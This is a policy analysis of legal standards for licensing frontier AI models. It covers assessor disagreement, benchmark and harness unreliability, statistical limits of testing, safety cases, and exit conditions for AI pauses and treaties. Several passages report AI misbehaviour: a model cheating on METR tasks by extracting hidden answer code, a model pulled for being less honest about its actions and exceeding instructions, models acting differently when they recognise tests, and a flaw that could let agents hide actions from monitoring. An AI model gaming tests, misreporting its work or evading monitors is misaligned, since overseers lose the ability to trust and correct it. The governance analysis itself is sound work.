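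Past decisions can make a standard more predictable, but they would help less under the FRONTIER Act. Each IVO follows its own plan, the public sees redacted reports, and the scheme doesn't bind one IVO to another's judgement. For example, Birch could ignore Alder's approval of a similar model.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles and probably making them more specific over time. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The recommendation depends on regulators closely supervising how companies apply the principles, and on governments urgently building the capacity to do so. Setting a "safe and secure" standard and leaving companies to interpret it would ignore these conditions.

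The FRONTIER Act fits the first stage of this plan, although it gives much of the supervision to private firms. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of enactment, which could be a step towards rules. But those requirements could remain vague for years. Congress could ask the Under Secretary to explain, whenever most IVOs adopt the same test, why that test should not become compulsory for all of them.

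### Europe's self-chosen limits

Under the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that signs the safety and security chapter must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies, unless tiers are unsuitable for that risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the developer may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. The developer must then explain why a model below its chosen limit is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its testing.

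Heron's maker might say that the model is acceptable as long as it cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. The company could specify the network, the number of attempts and the success rate, and an outsider could repeat the test. A rival might choose an easier network or allow a higher success rate, and both companies could claim to follow the Code.

The Code makes the criterion measurable but lets the company choose it, subject to the EU AI Office's supervision. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress sets one criterion for everyone, but nobody can measure it directly. The consequences differ too. A signatory to the Code commits not to go ahead if it finds the risk unacceptable, and to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market if necessary. But Heron's maker would make that finding itself, knowing how much money depended on it.

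A law could combine the two approaches by having the developer propose measurable tiers, as in the EU, and an independent assessor decide whether the limit was strict enough. Heron's maker would then have a numerical limit before it finished training the model, even if the law did not specify one.

### The case for a broad standard

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's technical standards out of the statute. He expects criteria that suit current models to become inaccurate or irrelevant, and thinks regulators may eventually need to consider how customers adapt and deploy a model as well as the model itself. A duty to keep benefits above risks would still make sense after such a change, but a limit on a particular test score might not.

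This is a good reason to keep numbers out of a statute, which Congress may take years to amend, but a weaker reason to keep them out of regulations, guidance or an individual approval, which officials can change more easily. The Under Secretary could publish a numerical limit one year and replace it the next without amending the statute.

A broad standard is also harder to game the way Volkswagen gamed its emissions tests, because Birch could change its questions, investigate an odd result or object to a danger that nobody had listed. But developers could influence the result in other ways. If Heron's maker persuaded Birch that the benefits were $250 billion instead of $50 billion, Heron would pass even with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The benefit estimate may be the easiest number in the calculation to inflate, because companies know much more than outsiders about their expected sales and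 customers.

Private assessors might also do the work better than a new government office. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues for licensing several bodies so that they can try different methods and specialize, for example in open models. Under Ball's scheme, developers would volunteer for certification, and victims could not sue certified developers for most harms caused by their customers' misuse. The FRONTIER Act makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives legal protection to the assessors.

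### Discretion, inconsistency and capture

Khan warns that "adaptive" institutions are also "discretionary" ones. A body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually the developer. She was writing about an OpenAI plan, but the problem also applies to IVOs. Her remedy is the process that federal agencies must follow when they change binding rules, including public comment and a reasoned explanation. The FRONTIER Act requires that process for the Under Secretary's regulations but places no similar duty on an IVO that revises its own metrics.

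Having several assessors is useful partly because they use different methods, so one may not repeat another's mistake. But each developer chooses its own IVO. King thinks competition will reward quality because no company wants a slow, incompetent or expensive assessor, but a company in a hurry may not want a strict one. With about five large customers in the market, an IVO that lost one could lose a fifth of its potential business. Credit rating agencies were similarly paid by the issuers of securities, and before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

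Fathom's answer is that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". That would deter verifiers from making mistakes that would become obvious. But if Heron had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, an IVO that wrongly approved it would have a 98% chance of seeing no catastrophe. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, which is probably a better safeguard than waiting for an accident.

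Lawsuits would put little additional pressure on IVOs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would agree to assess a model that might cause trillions of dollars of damage without some protection from lawsuits, but this protection makes the threat of licence revocation even more important.

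The government could do the assessments itself, which Khan suggests might be faster and more independent with so few labs. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counts both IVOs and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, among the strongest options for vetting models. CAISI would not depend on developers for its income, but it would answer to political appointees, which might worry a developer given the release decisions of June 2026.

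Officials could also define the standard and leave the testing to private firms. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by a Fathom author, describes CAISI deciding how much risk is acceptable, working with other agencies and outside experts. The piece seems to refer to the bill's June predecessor. The same number would then apply to Alder and Birch, although they could still disagree about whether Heron met it.

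Several smaller changes would make the existing test more predictable. The Under Secretary could give every IVO the same model to assess before licensing it, and publish how far their estimates differed. Officials could assign an IVO to each developer, so that developers could not choose a lenient one. Congress could say whether a model's benefits include those that existing models provide.

Congress could also decide in advance which estimate should count when competent assessors disagree. If a model had to pass on the highest estimate that any licensed IVO could reasonably defend, Heron would fail until better safeguards or evidence brought Birch's figure below 0.5%. If one favourable assessment were enough, Heron would pass today. The choice depends on how Congress weighs a delayed product against a possible catastrophe, and legislators can make it without knowing Heron's true risk.

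## Why frontier systems are hard to measure against a legal criterion

Alder and Birch disagreed because they were estimating the chance of something that had never happened. Legislators might still face such disputes if they set limits on things testers can count, such as the compute that went into Heron or the share of hacking tasks it completes, because these numbers are less reliable than they look. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. In June, an evaluator had published three figures for another model, and the largest was more than twenty times the smallest.

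### Proxies that go out of date

A compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of capability as developers learn to get more from each operation. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. Matching a 2024 model that took 10^26 operations to train would then take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027 and 6 × 10^24 in 2028. By 2028, a model as dangerous as the original would fall below both the European and American thresholds. A slower halving rate would only delay this.

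A single threshold may also suit some models badly from the start. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but used 10^23, a thousandth as many, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. And once a law attaches duties to a threshold, developers have a reason to stay just below it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

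On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different proxy in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in data it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability that the models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45% or more.

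Pachocki argues that better prediction has repeatedly brought new abilities, and that perplexity stays informative after ordinary tests become too easy. Perplexity also has an advantage over compute, because a more efficient algorithm might keep a model under a compute threshold, but the improvement would still show up in the model's perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an evaluator who makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

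However, perplexity mostly reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of data. It misses much of what developers add later, such as training in step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart, so a perplexity limit would have treated them as nearly equal. Pachocki himself acknowledged that reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*.

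Comparing companies would be even harder. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured its models on a snapshot of its own code. A rival could not reproduce the scores without that code. A developer could also lower its average loss per token by cutting text into shorter tokens. Averaging over bytes instead would fix that, but someone would still have to choose which text to test on.

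No one knows which new abilities will come with a given score. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say which, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A legislature that set its limit at 0.70 would be guessing which abilities that limit allowed.

Compute remains useful for deciding which developers must apply for a license, partly because it is hard to manipulate. *Legal Considerations* suggests keeping partially redundant measures, such as dataset size, as a backup. But an efficient model could fall below several input thresholds at once, so a coverage test meant to last also needs to measure what models can do.

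### Tests that become too easy

Capability tests go out of date too. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

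A test is saturated when models reach its maximum score. A saturated test can still be used to enforce a legal limit below that maximum. If the law says that Heron may complete at most half of a hacking test and Heron completes all of it, the test has shown that Heron is over the limit. Saturation becomes a problem when the law is concerned with a danger that takes more skill than the hardest question requires. A score of 100% on ExploitBench does not show how far Astra's ability exceeds what the test requires, so an authority could not use the test to distinguish a model that can attack a small firm from one that can attack a power grid.

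A harder test can restore the distinction for a while. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, both well below the maximum. The authority would need the harder test ready before models outgrew the old one, which took only fourteen months for FrontierMath Tier 4.

Long tasks are especially slow to prepare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and building tasks that occupy an expert for a week or a month takes a lot of expert time.

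### One model, several scores

Astra's two scores came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. The scores differed because the testers used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves. ARC Prize describes both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

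Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. Its score also depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning set to "low" but 35.2% with it set to "none". The reported score for the same model could therefore have been anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on the harness and reasoning setting.

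Similar gaps appear with other models:

- OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, as it explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).
- Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Nobody independent seems to have verified this.

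News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake, and a regulator in a hurry could make it too.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but a test that does, such as a hacking test, would have the same problem. If a statute capped Heron's score at 70% without specifying the harness, its maker could choose the harness that produced the lowest score. The criterion has to specify the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the model can use while it works. According to a summary of an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown in Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, companies' own safety policies often leave out the amount of computing.

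Fixing the set-up makes the result repeatable but could also make it less relevant. An attacker will use the best harness available, including one written after Heron's release. For a dangerous capability, the authority should probably test with the strongest set-up that skilled outsiders could assemble, and test again when a much better one appears.

METR (2026) calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because of a dispute about how to mark its answers. Sol often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness.

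| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If a law required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two of these methods but not under METR's usual one. The right method depends on what the legislature is worried about. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether a model can do a job as instructed. In a hacking test it might count as success, because a model that breaks into the marking system has shown some hacking ability.

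METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. Its estimates have wide ranges even without this difficulty. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Comparing two models under identical conditions avoids part of the problem, because it can show that deception has risen without establishing its exact rate. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

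A law requiring each model to do no worse than its predecessor would not guarantee safety, because the predecessor might have been unsafe and a more capable model can do more damage while misbehaving at the same rate.

### Faulty questions and familiar ones

Some benchmark problems are faulty. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and the revision cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In February, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for years to advertise their models. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that rejected correct solutions.

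That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The direction of the error matters for a legal limit. If the checks in a hacking test rejected working attacks, Heron would look less capable than it was and might get a licence it should not have. Its maker would have no reason to complain. An authority that lets developers challenge questions will hear mostly about the errors that hurt them, so it should pay someone else to look for errors that help them.

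OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A developer might go further and train on a test deliberately, especially if a licence depended on the result. This is less of a problem the more closely the test resembles real use. OpenAI built tests from failures its staff had seen while using a new model, and says that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in practice. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the tests were drawn from real use.

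Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in ordinary use.

### What a score can prove

Suppose the authority has solved all these problems. Its hacking test has 200 sound tasks, nobody has trained a model on them, and everyone accepts the set-up. Heron is allowed to complete at most 62% of the tasks, and it completes 120, or 60%.

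If the tasks are a random sample of the kind the authority cares about, and Heron's result on one doesn't affect the others, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 6.8 points. Heron's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. The legal line lies inside that range, so the test provides little evidence about which side Heron is on.

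A model with a true rate of 65%, which is over the limit, would score 62% or less about one time in five. If its maker could run the test three times with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the model would pass about half the time. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 2,300 tasks.

Tasks in a real test also tend to be related. Suppose the 200 tasks involve 20 computer networks, with ten tasks on each, and Heron either gets into a network and completes all ten or completes none. The testers then have only 20 independent results, and the range runs from about 39% to 81%.

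Safeguards raise a harder problem because the failures that matter are supposed to be rare. If Heron's safeguards fail on any one attempt with probability *p*, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *n* attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. That bound is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

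After 100 attempts without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or about 47,000 if the test plan allows one failure.

Automated testers can send 30,000 short requests fairly cheaply. But if each attempt is a long project and an expert needs an hour to check the result, the checking alone would take about 15 years of full-time work. Even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for some dangers, since an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

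The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Thirty thousand clean trials in English, with known attack techniques, reveal very little about how a system would respond to a new technique or a request in Welsh. Incident reports don't fill this gap, because a failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. When OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour in September 2026, it said they did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

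A legislature can still use statistics and write the uncertainty into the criterion, for example by requiring 30,000 clean attempts drawn at random from a specified set. Anyone with the records could check whether Heron met that condition, but the check would not establish whether the specified set resembles what people will do with Heron.

### Thresholds that end in judgement

"Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level for cybersecurity, according to Reuters. The company had preliminary evidence but no conclusive test score. It still began to treat the model as if it might be Critical, and on 1 September it classified Astra at that level.

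METR had to make a similar judgement about whether GPT-5.6 Sol met a different threshold, the Critical level for AI that improves itself. It had no time horizon it trusted, so it considered Sol's other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet the threshold. This seems a reasonable way to use poor measurements, but another evaluator with the same evidence could have been more worried, and readers could not have told from any published number which of them was right.

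"Cannot rule out" is a useful phrase for a drafter because a law could use it to treat a model as dangerous unless its developer showed otherwise. But no finite set of tests can rule out a capability completely, so a strict reading would eventually cover every capable model. The law would have to specify how much doubt is acceptable, perhaps by requiring substantial evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

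The duties a decision triggers can be much more definite than the decision itself. After the August determination, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra that involved tools. An inspector could time both steps of its response to a possible problem. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

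Under OpenAI's perplexity proposal, developers would agree not to go past a certain numerical score until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor models. It also conceded that interpreting shared standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

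### Repairs, and what they leave undecided

An authority could combine compute, several capability tests and expert opinion, so that one faulty test would matter less. Even then, the ranges for different models can overlap. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single index, which gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.1, with a range of about 151 to 155, and GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1, with a range of about 153 to 157. A legal threshold of 154 would separate the two models, though the overlap leaves little reason to think they belong on different sides.

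Somebody must also decide what to do when the indicators disagree. If Heron had to pass five independent tests, and each wrongly failed a safe model 5% of the time, a safe model would fail at least one of them 23% of the time. Requiring only three passes out of five would make wrongful failures rarer, but Heron could then pass despite a serious danger that only one test detected.

In the 200-task example, the authority could add a safety margin by lowering the pass mark from 62% to 56%. A model whose true rate was exactly 62% would then pass only about 5% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 58%, which is within the limit, would fail about two times in three. With this margin, most mistakes would harm the developer instead of the public, and statistics cannot determine how many of each kind to accept.

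A formula can give a margin for sampling error, but not for how much a better harness could raise a model's score. Astra's score rose by 37 points when the harness changed, and a margin that wide would block many models that pose no danger.

Hiding test questions makes it harder for developers to train on them, and renewing the questions keeps the test from becoming too easy. But a score of 60 on the 2027 test may not mean the same as 60 on the 2028 test. The authority can run a few older models on both versions and adjust the limit for any difference in difficulty. This works less well if the new test covers an ability the older models didn't have.

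A developer can stage a model's release by giving it to a small group first and watching what happens. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described failures that its pre-release tests had missed and that appeared only when some of its staff used a new model for long tasks. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before it restored limited use.

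This is strong evidence for releasing models in stages. It also shows that an authority that licensed only public release would have acted too late, since the failures occurred inside the company. Staged release works best for faults that are common and reversible. A few hundred careful users may never encounter a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and one failure might be too many if it involves a biological weapon. The authority still has to decide how many weeks without an observed failure justify the next stage.

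Outside auditors can examine records, computers and staff practices that a test of the model would miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

The arrangements of 2026 fell well short of that. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In another review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said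 it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A licensing law that required "a completed audit" would have been satisfied at that point, so the law should also require the auditor to confirm the repairs.

Brundage and colleagues add that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their models and software. They recommend that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

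### Safety cases as a compliance criterion

A safety case is an argument meant to connect all this evidence. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Unlike a list of passed tests, a safety case has to explain why those tests are enough.

Heron's maker might claim that offering the model through its own website creates no unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack. It could support the claim as follows:

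1. Without safeguards, Heron can break into small networks but not well-defended ones. The evidence is a hacking test run with the strongest harness available.
2. The safeguards stop almost all attempts to use this ability. The evidence is 30,000 clean trials.
3. Monitoring catches most of the remaining attempts before they do serious damage. The evidence is a series of staged attacks.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards. The evidence is a failed theft by hired experts.

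An assessor can challenge specific steps in this argument. For instance, the 30,000 trials may have covered only known techniques, or the staged attacks may have been easier to spot than real ones. Such an argument would also help with the problem created by the nuclear statute's phrase "necessary and sufficient". If engineers discovered a danger that the tests did not cover, the argument would be visibly incomplete, and the authority could refuse the licence until the company completed it.

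But even when an argument is complete, someone must decide whether it is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. If a statute required only "an adequate safety case", Alder could accept Heron's and Birch could reject it, as they did under the FRONTIER Act.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI included safety cases in its guidelines for frontier training. It called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but not the use or release of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models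 safer*. Some of their practices can be checked, such as keeping unalterable records of AI agents' actions and automatically pausing a training run after a serious alert.

By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company therefore still assesses its own models. A licensing statute could keep the same stages but give the final decision to an authority.

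It would then need rules about evidence. OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence and set a minimum level of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. A useful minimum might require every safety case to report the harness, number of trials and confidence interval for each test, and include a written challenge to its argument by people the developer did not choose. An official could check these items in an afternoon and reject an incomplete case without judging whether Heron was safe.

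The legislature should specify separately how much risk is acceptable and who decides when the evidence is mixed. Any approval should also depend on the assumptions in the safety case remaining true. If Heron's maker had shown that the model could not break into a well-defended network, and a hobbyist then published a harness that let it do so, the company should have to stop relying on that part of the argument and submit a new one.

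## When a pause or emergency order should end

An approval for Heron could lapse when one of the assumptions behind it stopped being true, whereas a pause needs a provision that sets out when work may start again. The drafter has to choose a condition for lifting the pause and decide what happens if people disagree about whether it has been met. A company that fails to get a licence can keep improving its model, but a company under a general pause may have to wait for a treaty conference, an opinion poll or a new government department.

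### Five ways to write the ending

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Of the possible conditions for lifting a pause, a fixed period is the easiest to check. But the signatories asked for "at least" six months without saying who would decide whether to extend the pause if the protocols weren't ready. No major lab paused in response, so nobody had to make that decision.

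The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, set a condition for ending a prohibition rather than a date. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this condition and proposes a treaty to put the prohibition into effect.

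The test covers the right things, but honest people could disagree for years about whether it had been met. "Broad" could mean 70% of scientists or 95%, and the scientists could be everyone who publishes on machine learning or only those who study AI safety. A drafter could make the test measurable by requiring, say, agreement from 90% of a named panel and 60% support in polls in every signatory country. People would then argue about who sits on the panel and how the pollsters word the question.

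Governments that can't yet write a test for ending a pause can start the pause and appoint a body to write the test later. The Sanders-Casar pause comes close to this, since it would last until a new regulator was ready to review models. Governments can also let an official stop work for a few weeks or months at a time, so that the restriction ends unless the official justifies renewing it. The FRONTIER Act would do this for individual models.

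Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also prohibit superintelligence itself, apparently permanently. Someone who found a safe way to build it would need Congress to repeal the ban, which would take a majority in the House, probably 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A permanent ban also makes the definition of superintelligence very important, because a developer whose system meets the definition can't do anything to qualify for approval.

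| Design | What ends the restriction | What happens if nobody can agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | The date | It ends |
| Substantive test | A finding that the world has met the test | It continues |
| Test written later | Meeting the test that a new body writes | It depends on the fallback in the text |
| Renewable short order | An official's failure to renew it | It ends |
| Permanent ban | Repeal | It continues |

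### How Finke grades the options

People who propose limits on AI have written much less about how the limits should end than about the limits themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through the ending for one scenario, in which NATO members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Some other countries stay outside the agreement, well behind but able to catch up. No signatory can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations.

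In this scenario the signatories could raise the cap in steps. Finke calls a condition for each step a "relaxation condition" and a condition that permanently ends the agreement a "termination condition."

Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear weapons (START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons), missile defence, biological weapons and warships, and in the Paris Agreement and the ozone agreements. None of them has a clause that ends the treaty once particular criteria are met. Their provisions for ending obligations mainly cover a country that wants to leave early. START, for example, ran for 15 years with the option of an extension, and either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause.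 North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't accept that its withdrawal was valid.

An AI agreement with a substantive condition for lifting its limits would therefore have no precedent among these treaties. That isn't strong evidence against including such a condition, because nobody expects research to make nuclear weapons safe, so arms treaty negotiators had little reason to specify when the limits would become unnecessary.

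Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies are trying to satisfy it and opponents are trying to block it;
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that it has been met;
- preservation of sovereignty, which includes a plausible way out for a government that changes its mind;
- precedent in earlier agreements.

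Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments expect large economic gains from AI and fear it about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Possible condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few or no AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
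| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Test written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The fixed time limit scores low on accuracy partly because developers who expected it to expire could use the pause to prepare to race. A global AI project could end the competition between companies, but if the agreement could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could keep it in force by staying out.

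"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only candidate with a high grade for accuracy. Signatories could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke expects governments to resist handing over such a broad judgement. They might prefer to give the council a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the cap as researchers solved them. The list might include proving mathematically that a useful AI system meets its safety requirements and building a capable model whose outputs people could fully explain.

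The medium grade for incidents looks generous. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors, so someone would have to choose an acceptable number above zero. Someone opposed to relaxing the cap could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke acknowledges that a year with few incidents under the cap would be weak evidence about the larger models developers would train once the cap rose.

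Finke recommends combining several of the candidates. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous effects on society. Those conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A signatory could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and a signatory should be able to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

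The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer two years before they agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, with immediate restrictions followed by research on how to lift them. This seems sensible for a technology that could change a lot in two years.

But the recommended design has no grade for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks first, because its accuracy depends on what the organization eventually writes. The fallback also favours ending the agreement. If the United States wants to resume and China doesn't, the United States can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension, and the agreement presumably expires without any test. Finke suggests that approval from a subset of signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, but this would help only if the subset excluded whichever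 signatory was blocking.

### The exit terms in MIRI's treaty

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The United States and China would be the first members, and each would have a veto in the governing Executive Council.

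Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They list some possible conditions for lifting it:

- a strong research field with a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
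- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously.

World leaders might add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are in the explanatory paper, but none of the fifteen articles that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes contains a condition for lifting the restrictions. The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and its members would hold a review conference every three years. If members could not agree on anything at a conference, the restrictions would continue.

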